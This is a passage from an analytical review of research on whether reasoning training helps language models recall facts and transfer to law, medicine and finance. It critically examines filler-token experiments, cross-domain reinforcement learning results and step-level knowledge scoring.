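One possible explanation is that a longer text before the answer gives the model more computation, whatever the text says, because the model does a certain amount of computation for each token. Gekhman and colleagues call this a computational buffer. To test it, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think.", repeated until the filler was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length of the filler matters, apart from any benefit of being in reasoning mode.

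On SimpleQA, using more contentless filler in place of reasoning improved results up to about 2,048 tokens, but 4,096 or more made them worse. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy level off at around 4,000 tokens and attributed this to missing knowledge. In the filler experiment, the questions and weights were the same at every length, so accuracy that stops rising with more tokens needn't mean that a model has run out of facts.

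However, filler never worked as well as real reasoning, so the content must matter too. When a model reasons about a simple factual question, it mostly lists possible answers and recalls related facts, and it rarely derives anything. The researchers suspected that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking about one thing reminds people of related things. They call this factual priming.

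To test it, they used a language model to extract the facts from each piece of reasoning. They removed any that repeated the question or linked an answer to it, and gave the remaining list back to the model with reasoning switched off. The lists helped much more than filler of similar length and recovered most of the gain in pass@k. When they replaced the reasoning with the list and left reasoning switched on, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full reasoning.

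Their example is the question "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" Without reasoning, the model incorrectly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly ended with Birendra. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the prompt included the first nine kings. This is a slightly awkward example of priming, because the question involves counting and the list of nine kings removes the need to count. Many other questions in the two sets don't depend on such a list.

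The filler may matter more than this suggests in ordinary use, where a model gives one answer. In a later experiment, the same model averaged 27.9% on SimpleQA and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, apparently with normal reasoning. Scores with the filler were within two points of both averages. Recalled facts may help mainly with answers that a model reaches only once in many attempts.

On their own, models also don't make the best use of reasoning to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and found that the models recalled facts better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need in mathematics. They also found that reinforcement learning on factual questions can improve recall further.

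### When the recalled facts are false

A model that recalls related facts while reasoning can also generate false ones. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 reasoning traces for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact against web search. On SimpleQA, the final answer was correct in 41.4% of samples whose facts were all true and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

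Hard questions probably cause both invented facts and wrong answers, so question difficulty could explain much of that difference. The researchers therefore compared samples of reasoning on the same question. For each question, they plotted accuracy in samples with false facts against accuracy in samples with only true ones, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope of 1 would suggest that false facts had no effect. Some of the shortfall may be noise, since the accuracy for a question can be based on as few as ten samples, and this kind of noise flattens a fitted line. A failure of recall on one attempt may also lead the model to get both the supporting fact and the answer wrong, without one error causing the other.

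Still, this is a plausible explanation for why "Wait" led a model in *m1* to abandon a correct answer. In each extra round of reasoning, a model could either recall the right fact or make one up.

In a simulation, keeping only the reasoning that mentioned facts, all of them true, raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. The simulation used web search to identify the true facts, so the model did not achieve this improvement from its own memory.

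### Medical codes

The evidence so far concerns general knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and Mireshghallah, 2025) tests more specialised knowledge, the numerical codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses and procedures. One question is what code 57.95 means in ICD-9-CM, an American version of the international disease classification. The options are relieving pressure in the eye, replacing a urinary catheter, fusing a joint and taking a biopsy of the heart.

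DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning, picked the eye procedure. DeepSeek-R1 first identified the code's chapter and identified codes beginning with 57 as bladder codes, then correctly chose the catheter.

The researchers then tried to get the same behaviour out of V3 with a structured prompt. They instructed the model to recall the part of the hierarchy that the code belongs to and then eliminate the options one at a time. These are the scores on MedConceptsQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about medical codes, based on the majority of three answers.

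| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 54.1 | 77.8 | 23.7 |
| Explain the answer | 63.2 | 79.0 | 15.8 |
| Structured prompt | 71.7 | 79.2 | 7.5 |

A structured prompt that contains no medical facts closed about two-thirds of the gap, so V3 must already have had much of the knowledge it needed. The gap between Qwen2.5-32B and its reasoning-trained counterpart, QwQ-32B, shrank from 10.3 points to 3.6. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B overtook the reasoning version, partly because the structured prompt made the reasoning version worse. The gaps on patent codes were smaller and less regular.

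How far this result applies to medicine in general depends on what information the prompt led the model to recall. Only one of the four options concerns the urinary tract, so a model can answer correctly if it has stored what the 57 codes cover, even if it has stored nothing about 57.95 itself. Codes are unusual in showing their category this way, since a name like "cisplatin" doesn't indicate that the drug can harm hearing.

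Zhang and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with R1's advantage, but R1 also went through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Copying R1's reasoning doesn't seem to be enough to gain that advantage. With the answer-only prompt, a 32B Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 37.5%, against 37.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. With the structured prompt, it scored 44.7%, against 46.9%. The *m1* models, also distilled from R1, may not have gained this kind of recall.

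Another test used the patent codes, which form a tree. The models had to find the closest category that contains two given codes. On questions where they had to recall at least five intermediate categories, R1 recalled the path through the tree more accurately than V3 (0.597 out of 1, against 0.503), but each model got 67.7% of the final answers right. On shorter paths, R1 did better on both measures.

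A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. The researchers also compared these lists in the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B and in versions with further training. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For statements such as "Code 57.95 refers to urinary catheter replacement", similarity stayed between 0.85 and 0.92 in most layers. For questions such as "What is the medical code 57.95?", it fell to between 0.65 and 0.73 in the middle layers. The researchers conclude that the further training changed how the model handles a question but not the facts it stores.

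This evidence is weaker than it looks. The statement contains the answer, so two models could represent it similarly even if neither could have recalled the catheter. Representations of questions also changed more than those of statements in the version trained only to follow instructions, so the pattern isn't specific to reasoning or to reinforcement learning. The results from the structured prompt are much more persuasive.

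### How much frontier models know about the professions

If frontier models have stored nearly everything and can recall most of it, they should do well on professional questions without looking anything up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, the humanities, and science and engineering. One question asks how many arteries cross the rim of the pelvis in adult men. Another asks for a 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law. Models get no documents or tools and are instructed to decline if they aren't confident.

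When Omniscience launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. On WikiProfile, GPT-5 with thinking gets credit for 84% of the facts, even though each fact requires passing four questions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Omniscience questions were tested on frontier models to make sure they were difficult, and a model that declines to answer loses accuracy. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that results on Wikipedia facts carry over to professional knowledge.

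Scores have risen fast since then. Claude Fable 5.1 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026 with 67%. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, and the same model leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 68%. Even at its highest reasoning setting, the best model still fails to correctly answer about a third of the questions from memory.

That third could consist of facts the model never learned, facts it can't recall, or answers it was too unsure to give. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does the rise from 39%, since newer models may have learned more facts or may recall the same facts better. The company doesn't publish accuracy for each profession. Its comparison of fields uses a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and shows only how models rank against each other.

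Those rankings are weak evidence that some professional facts are missing from the models. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, Grok 4 in health and GPT-5.1 in business. If recall were a general skill and the models had all stored much the same facts, one model should have led in every field. The different leaders suggest that the models had learned different things. The evidence is weak because the net score also rewards a model for declining questions it would otherwise get wrong, and models may be better at that in some fields than in others.

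## The view that other fields need a different kind of reasoning

Suppose a contract requires a seller to deliver "promptly", and the seller delivers after nine days. A judge who knows every relevant rule still has to decide whether nine days was prompt, which depends on the goods, the trade and what the parties expected. Unlike in algebra, no sequence of steps determines the answer. On the third view, law, medicine and finance are full of such questions, and practice at mathematics and code doesn't prepare a model for them, however many facts it has.

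*Breaking Barriers*, by Hu and colleagues, makes the fullest case for this view. It calls reasoning *structured* when the solution follows deterministic steps in a precise notation, as in mathematics and code. *Unstructured* reasoning has no fixed order of steps or symbolic notation and relies on judgement. The paper also defines unstructured reasoning as needing broader knowledge of the world, so this view is hard to test separately from the view that models lack facts.

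### Eighteen models and sixteen tests

Hu and colleagues first studied models that other developers had trained. They searched 466 models on the website Hugging Face, confirmed that 31 had gone through reinforcement learning, and compared 18 of those with the models they were trained from. Four of the 16 benchmarks test mathematics and seven test code. Hu and colleagues call the other five knowledge-intensive: PubMedQA and MedQA for medicine, LegalBench for law, FinBench for finance, and TabFact for checking statements against tables.

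For each model, they calculated the change in accuracy over a group of tests *D*, giving more weight to tests with more answers:

$$\Delta^{(D)} = \frac{\sum_{t \in D} n_t \,(A_t^{\text{after}} - A_t^{\text{before}})}{\sum_{t \in D} n_t}$$

Here *A* is accuracy on test *t*, and *n* is the number of problems times the number of attempts at each. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the fields they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others. Those trained only on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tests.

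Three of the 18 models lost between 23 and 28 points outside their training fields, while the other 15 gained 1.34 points on average. A few large gains pull that average up, so the medians are more informative. The median change was a gain of about 1.7 points inside the training fields and a loss of about 2.5 outside. Thirteen of the 18 models did better inside than outside. The gap is probably real, though smaller and less regular than the averages suggest.

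Many of the extreme scores look like failures to answer in the expected form. A Skywork model trained on mathematics and code fell from 26.6% to 2.5% on MedQA and from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact. Guessing on TabFact's true-or-false questions should be right about half the time, so a model that scores 7.1% is probably giving answers the grader can't read. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model rose from 5.2% to 40.1% on MedQA after reinforcement learning on code, and it can't have learned that much medicine from programming.

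### One small model, trained three ways

Most of the 18 models differ in their data, algorithms and settings, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained three copies with GRPO, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive reasoning.

Training on mathematics also improved the model's performance on code, but training on code did little for its mathematics. Both made it worse on the knowledge-intensive tests overall. Training on knowledge-intensive problems produced a statistically significant improvement in mathematics and left code roughly unchanged, but it made the model significantly worse on the knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning is the broader skill and contains the structured kind. They attribute the poor results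 of training on knowledge-intensive problems, when tested on the same kind of problem, to the variety of unstructured tasks, which share no template.

These are the scores behind the knowledge-intensive results, in percent.

| Benchmark | Before training | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge-intensive problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
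| TabFact | 66.8 | 67.8 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Despite their different training, all three copies improved on PubMedQA, declined on MedQA, stayed level on LegalBench and lost the most on FinBench. If the kind of reasoning in the training data decided the outcome, the third copy should have changed differently from the other two. DeepCoder-14B, a larger model trained on code, also dropped on FinBench, from 72% to 50%, while its medical and legal scores hardly changed, so FinBench itself may have a problem.

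The MedQA result is weak evidence about reasoning. A score of 26.1% is about what guessing would score on a test with four options, and a model that small probably lacks most of the facts it needs, as the smallest Gemma model did on WikiProfile. Missing facts would therefore produce the same flat result.

The choice of training problems adds another difficulty. Hu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to filter the knowledge-intensive set, removing questions that only require recalling a fact. That made sense for a study of reasoning, but it removed the most direct practice at recall. The third copy's training reward rose by 71%, so it did learn from its 40,000 problems, but what it learned may not have helped on MedQA if that test mostly requires recall.

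The scores also vary between runs. The paper includes two sets of results for what appears to be the same recipe, one pass through the mathematics problems. One run scores 23.3% on MedQA and 87.1% on MATH-500, while the other scores 30.8% and 72.6%, so differences of two or three points in the table could easily be noise.

Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and concluded that the pattern held, because the model gained 6.47 points on mathematics and only 1.41 elsewhere. The individual scores contradict this, rising on most of the knowledge-intensive tests and falling sharply on one of the coding tests. MedQA rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, TabFact from 55.3% to 66.2% and PubMedQA from 46.7% to 51.8%, while MBPP, a test of short programs, fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model medicine, so it must have become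 better at using facts it already had or at giving answers the grader could read.

The finding that knowledge-intensive training helps with mathematics is also less certain than it looks. The average gain is 21.40 points in the comparison of existing models, but both finance-trained models got worse on AMC 2023, a high-school competition. The large average seems to come from an Nvidia model whose score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 2.9% to 56.2%. Hu and colleagues list this model's reinforcement learning data as instruction following, but they compare it with Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1, so the gain includes the effect of anything else Nvidia did to the model.

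### Measuring the distance between kinds of reasoning

Hu and colleagues also tried to measure how much a model's reasoning differs between areas. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks, up to 100 from each benchmark. They then used GPT-4o to label each step of its reasoning as restating the question, setting up the problem, planning, carrying out a step, considering cases, checking, giving the final answer, or other.

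This gives each area a distribution, such as 40% of steps spent on carrying out the work and 10% on planning. To compare two distributions *P* and *Q*, the researchers used the Jeffreys divergence, which in its usual form is

$$J(P,Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum runs over the labels, and *p* and *q* are the shares of steps with each label. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. If one area splits its steps 60–40 between two labels and another splits them 40–60, it is about 0.16.

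| Areas compared | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 0.18 |
| Mathematics and knowledge-intensive | 0.29 |
| Code and knowledge-intensive | 0.69 |
| Average between tests within mathematics | 0.15 |
| Average between tests within code | 0.14 |
| Average between tests within the knowledge-intensive area | 0.19 |

Mathematics and code are the closest pair, as the theory requires, but the measure predicts the rest of the transfer results poorly. It is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why knowledge-intensive training helped mathematics while mathematics training didn't help the knowledge-intensive area. Code is more than twice as far from the knowledge-intensive area as mathematics is, yet the copies trained on code and on mathematics scored within three points of each other on all five knowledge-intensive tests, and the code copy scored higher on three of them.

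The labels don't separate reasoning from knowledge either. Claude spent more of its steps on setup in the knowledge-intensive tasks, where Hu and colleagues explain that setup includes recalling background information. Part of the measured distance may come from this extra recall.

### Which fields gain from training on others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much better transfer with a larger model. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone, once with reinforcement learning and once by distillation from a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GPQA Diamond from 42.6% to 57.7%, and on ACPBench, a planning test, from 10.7% to 65.4%. On HeadQA, a set of medical questions, the score rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. The distilled version gained nearly as much on GPQA Diamond but dropped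 to 34.8% on HeadQA.

Training on mathematics can help with graduate science, which doesn't fit a simple division between structured subjects and everything else. The small gain on HeadQA is consistent with all three views, since medicine may need different reasoning, facts the model lacks, or facts it has learned but can't recall.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. They built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Simulation means predicting a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, without running the program. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of the six fields separately, and on all 18,000 together.

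The model improved readily at mathematics, code and science when it trained on other fields, but it improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless it trained on the field being tested. Training on the mixed set worked about as well as training on the specialised sets, and sometimes better.

The logic results are the best evidence for the third view, because they show transfer failing even when the model needs no outside facts. A zebra puzzle gives all the clues needed to work out something such as who lives in which house. Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B, which other researchers had trained mainly on mathematics, scored 0.5% on these puzzles, while the 32B model trained on all of Guru scored 45.2%. The mathematics-trained model did better on GPQA Diamond, with 55.7% against 50.6%. Training on mathematics didn't make it a general reasoner, though its near-zero puzzle score may partly reflect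 the form of its answers.

Science, the most fact-dependent of the six fields, was among those that gained. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so training on almost anything brings out what the base models already learned. Logic puzzles and program simulation are rarer in pretraining, so the model has to learn those skills from scratch. This explanation resembles the view that models store facts but fail to recall them, except that it also covers skills.

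The researchers didn't measure how much of each field the models had already seen, though, and the difficulty of the tests could explain some of the pattern. Even in mathematics and code, training on other fields raised scores on the easier tests but raised them much less on the harder ones. Transfer from mathematics to code also depends on the difficulty of the mathematics problems used in training. When the researchers trained the 7B model on harder mathematics instead of a mixture of difficulties, its score on the 2024 invitational exam was 5.9 points higher, but its score on HumanEval, an easy coding test, was 9.2 points lower.

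*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems each from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Every kind of training raised the model's mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Training on each field also raised its science score, measured on GPQA, but the gains were less even.

| Training field | GPQA at the first step (%) | GPQA at the last step (%) |
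|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10.66 | 19.61 |
| Logic | 8.12 | 21.50 |
| Puzzles | 10.66 | 29.20 |
| Science | 9.64 | 36.92 |

Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on other fields can partly activate scientific reasoning. But much of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer and pick a letter. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model that starts near 10% must often fail to give a usable answer. After training on mathematics or logic, the model still scored below 25%. The science training set contained only multiple-choice questions, so it would have taught both skills.

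The order of training also made a large difference. A model trained on science alone scored 38.3% on GPQA, but further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4%. Training on mathematics first and then science gave a score of 40.8%. The 5,000 mathematics problems more likely changed how the model approached the questions or gave its answers than erased its knowledge of science. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of pretraining, shared knowledge and the training process itself.

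Even mathematics and code, the closest pair in Hu and colleagues' measurements, don't reliably help each other. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics. The model's average score on two sets of logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%. Its score on HumanEval rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, but its score on MBPP, which also asks for short programs, fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. If the kind of reasoning decided the result, scores on two such similar tests should have moved together.

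Training on code made the same base model worse at mathematics, but it improved the mathematics performance of a version already trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues traced part of the base model's decline to rigid answer formats it had learned from the coding problems, which kept the grader from finding its answers.

Researchers disagree about which field benefits most easily from training on other fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares statistical bounds on performance across mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning. Nine of the 12 pairings of a training field with a different test field improved on the base model. Mathematics was the most useful field to train on but the hardest to improve by training on other fields, whereas Yang, Wang and colleagues found it the easiest to improve.

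### Choosing the wrong strategy

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains more precisely how training on one subject could harm performance on another. In this account, the model answers a question by first picking a strategy and then carrying it out. Training makes the model prefer the strategies that were rewarded, and that preference spreads to any question the model represents similarly to the training questions.

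Let π₀ be the model's probability of choosing strategy *z* before training and π after it. For a new question *x′* and training questions *x₁* to *xₙ*, their result is

$$\pi(z \mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\frac{\pi(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}$$

where *cᵢ* measures how much the new question overlaps with training question *i*. Suppose a model answers a legal question by calculating towards a single result 30% of the time, and by comparing the rule with the circumstances 70% of the time. Training on one mathematics problem doubles the probability of the first strategy there and halves that of the second. If the overlap is 1, the model now calculates on the legal question about 63% of the time. If the overlap is 0, nothing changes. A model could therefore get worse at law without losing any legal knowledge.

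The researchers compared 16 answers per question from Qwen3-14B-Base, before and after mathematics training, on 240 questions from six benchmarks. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's samples. These results support the idea that training changes which strategies a model prefers. The formula relies on simplifying assumptions, such as that the training questions don't overlap with each other, and the researchers claim only that their results match its qualitative predictions.

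They also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and its results on many tests outside mathematics moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. This counts against Hu and colleagues, who blame poor transfer on reinforcement learning rather than on the base model. If law or medicine simply required a different kind of reasoning from mathematics, two models given identical training should have moved in roughly the same direction. Under the strategy account, they could move in different directions, because the outcome also depends on the strategies each model tended to use before training.

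This account partly merges the second and third views, because recalling the relevant rule before applying it is a reasoning strategy. If mathematics training makes a model less likely to use that strategy, the model has a reasoning problem that looks like a failure of recall.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An unchanged medical score after mathematics training is compatible with all three views. A better test would give a model the same questions before and after that training, both with and without the necessary facts in the prompt. The completion test that Calderon and colleagues use could then show whether the original model had stored those facts.

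| What limits the model | Gain from mathematics training, closed-book | Gain with the facts supplied | Completion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts it never learned | Small | Large | Fails |
| Facts it can't recall | Small | Large | Passes |
| A different kind of reasoning | Small | Small | Passes or fails |

The supplied facts must not give away the answer or the reasoning. For example, a prompt that states only what cisplatin does would reveal which drug matters in the bladder question. The questions must also stay hard enough to leave room for improvement. The grader must accept answers in any reasonable form, or the experiment would repeat the formatting problems in the existing results.

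The scores from Hu and colleagues allow a rough comparison between tests that supply reference material and tests that don't. Mathematics training raised the small Qwen model's score by 2.0 points on PubMedQA, which supplies an abstract, and by 1.0 point on TabFact, which supplies a table. The model's score fell by 2.8 points on MedQA, which supplies no reference text. Both views about facts predict changes in these directions, but the differences are within the variation between runs.

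LegalBench fits the third view better. Many of its questions include the text to interpret, so a shortage of facts should matter less, yet every training run in the controlled experiments left the score between 58.0% and 59.1%. Before training, the Qwen and Llama models scored 58.6% and 58.7%. Such similar scores from unrelated models might mean that both mostly answer with the most common label. If so, the test would be too insensitive to detect better legal reasoning in models of this size.

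## Telling knowledge errors from reasoning errors

Some researchers separate factual errors from faulty reasoning by checking each step of a model's chain of thought. Others sort questions by whether they mainly test memory or inference, then compare a model's scores on the two kinds.

### Scoring each step

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, give each chain of thought one score for its facts and another for its progress towards the answer. They split the reasoning into steps and extract the factual claim from each. For each claim, they retrieve a passage from a medical textbook and have GPT-4o judge whether the two agree. The score for facts, called the Knowledge Index, is the share of steps whose claims agree with the retrieved passages.

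Information Gain measures how much each reasoning step reduces uncertainty about the final answer. It uses perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the answer's probability, so an answer with a 25% probability has a perplexity of 4 and one with a 100% probability has a perplexity of 1.

For a chain of *n* steps, let *vᵢ* be 1 if the claim in step *i* agrees with the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Pᵢ* be the perplexity of the answer after step *i*, and *P₀* its perplexity given only the question. Then

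$$\text{Knowledge Index} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \qquad\quad \text{Information Gain} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(P_{i-1} - P_i\right)$$

Here is how the two scores would work on the bladder question, using invented steps and numbers. The perplexity before the first step is 4.0.

| Step | Claim correct? | Perplexity afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A sensorineural loss points to the inner ear or its nerve. | Yes | 3.2 | 0.8 |
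| 2. The drug is probably cisplatin, which ruptures the eardrum. | No | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3. The kidneys clear most cisplatin from the body. | Yes | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 4. Cisplatin kills tumour cells by cross-linking their DNA. | Yes | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Three of the four claims are correct, so the Knowledge Index is 75%. The gains add up to 2.9, so the Information Gain, which is their average, is about 0.73. Step 2 contributes the most to finding the answer, even though its claim about the eardrum is false. Step 3 is true but doesn't help find the answer. Wu and colleagues introduced two scores because neither case shows up in accuracy alone.

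The Knowledge Index measures the facts a model writes, which may differ from the facts it has stored. A false claim lowers the score equally whether the model never learned the right fact or failed to recall it. Leaving out a crucial fact doesn't lower the score.

Information Gain has a different problem. Each perplexity except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus, so the sum reduces to

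$$\text{Information Gain} = \frac{P_0 - P_n}{n}$$

If a model takes eight steps instead of four to lower perplexity from 4.0 to 1.1, its score halves. The score therefore penalises longer reasoning even when it lowers perplexity by the same amount.

### Medical training and the two scores

Wu and colleagues took two 7-billion-parameter models, the plain Qwen2.5-7B and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and trained them on medical questions. They used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or one followed by the other.

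| Model and medical training | Knowledge Index | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Qwen, none | 49.71 | 48.2 |
| Plain Qwen, reinforcement learning only | 60.24 | 49.8 |
| Plain Qwen, fine-tuning only | 63.40 | 52.79 |
| Plain Qwen, both | 64.2 | 60.02 |
| Distilled Qwen, fine-tuning only | 56.5 | 38.07 |
| Distilled Qwen, both | 54.3 | 31.48 |

The accuracies in the first two rows come from a confusingly worded sentence in the paper, so they are less certain than the rest.

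After the same medical training, the plain model beat the distilled one by 15 points with fine-tuning alone and by 29 points with both training methods. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general reasoning ability a model gets from R1 doesn't transfer well to medicine.

However, the two models didn't start out equally good at answering medical questions. DeepSeek built its 7B distilled model on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics. *Reasoning or Knowledge* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this distilled model, without any medical training, scored 31.1% on MedQA, against 51.3% for the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen. Much of the gap may therefore come from medical knowledge that the mathematics version lacked or had lost before Wu and colleagues began.

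Learning to imitate R1's reasoning did not make a Llama model better at medicine either, which further supports their conclusion. Thapa and colleagues found that an 8B Llama distilled from R1 scored 50.8% on MedQA, while the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama scored 64.2% when they asked it to reason step by step.

Supervised fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues say supplies knowledge that medicine requires, raised the plain model's Knowledge Index by 13.7 points. But reinforcement learning alone raised it by 10.5 points without showing the model any worked examples. Wu and colleagues attribute this second gain to pruning, in which the model learns to leave out inaccurate or irrelevant claims. A model that only stops making doubtful claims will have a higher Knowledge Index without knowing more.

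Across medicine and mathematics, fine-tuning lowered Information Gain by an average of 38.9% compared with untrained models. Wu and colleagues interpret this drop as damage to the models' reasoning. Some or all of the drop could instead come from longer answers, since doubling the number of steps would halve the score.

### A correlation based on four models

The paper reports a correlation of 0.998 between the Knowledge Index and accuracy in medicine. If this held generally, factual correctness would explain almost all the difference in accuracy between medical models. Reproducing the correlation from the last four rows of the table requires changing one of them, the row for the plain model with both kinds of training. The table gives that model's average accuracy as 60.02%, while the text gives it as 54.06%.

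For Knowledge Index scores *x* and accuracies *y*, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \,\sum (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

With 54.06, this is 164.4 / √(73.3 × 370.3) ≈ 0.998. With 60.02, it is 191.8 / √(73.3 × 515.7) ≈ 0.987.

The small number of models matters more than the difference between 0.998 and 0.987. With four points, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.987 runs from about 0.5 to 1, so even a moderate correlation would fit the data. The correlation also mostly reflects the gap between the two starting models, because both plain models score high on both measures and both distilled models score low.

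Adding the first two rows of the table lowers the correlation to about 0.62. The untrained Qwen model has the lowest Knowledge Index of the six, yet it is about 10 points more accurate than the better of the two distilled models. Six models are still too few to show how strong the relationship is, but these results don't suggest that it is nearly perfect.

Wu and colleagues posted the preprint on 2 June 2025 and have not replaced it with a corrected version. The *Knowledge or Reasoning?* project page repeats the original claims. It also states that reinforcement learning slightly improved the distilled model's general performance, which is hard to reconcile with a fall in average accuracy from 38.07% to 31.48%.

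### How much depends on the judge

Every Knowledge Index score in the paper relies on GPT-4o's judgement. If GPT-4o is stricter with one style of writing, or if the search returns a passage that doesn't cover the claim, the score changes even though the model's facts are the same.

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a choice can matter. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical reasoning written by a DeepSeek-V3 model, then had a different model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step individually. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the step, and told it to judge only the facts and ignore tone and confidence. In a separate check, a clinician marked 150 steps without knowing which model had written them.

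| Measure (%) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA accuracy, one answer | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| MedQA accuracy, most common of 64 answers | 74.7 | 84.4 | – |
| Steps with a factual error, judged by Kimi | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| Steps with a factual error, judged by the clinician | 27.4 | 40.7 | 2.4 |

After fine-tuning, accuracy went up, and so did the share of steps with false claims. That share rose from 22.1% to 37.5% even on the 784 questions that the model got right both before and after fine-tuning, so errors in wrong answers don't fully explain the increase.

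The absolute error rates depend heavily on the judge. Kimi found errors in 17.3% of the teacher's steps and the clinician in 2.4%, though they didn't judge the same set of steps. Jiang and colleagues also tried two smaller judges, whose agreement with each other was only moderate (a kappa of 0.434, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Errors rose after fine-tuning under every judge and prompt they kept, by between 7.7 and 19.8 percentage points. The error rate the clinician found also rose, from 27.4% to 40.7%, but this could be chance because the clinician judged only about 50 steps from each model.

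A single judge can be useful for comparing a model before and after training, but its scores shouldn't be read as the true share of correct facts. The same applies to the Knowledge Index, so its rise from 49.71 to 63.40 is better evidence than either number alone.

It is harder to explain why fine-tuning improved factual accuracy in one study and reduced it in the other, but the starting models may be part of the reason. Jiang and colleagues found that fine-tuning increased errors in Llama-3.1-8B and in Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, but reduced them in Mistral-7B, which began with much lower accuracy and many more errors. The researchers suggest that a weak model gains basic competence from the teacher's examples, while a capable one learns to write like an expert without having the necessary knowledge. The plain Qwen2.5-7B may have been more like Mistral, since about half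 of its claims failed the textbook check. The two studies also define errors differently, which could account for some of the disagreement.

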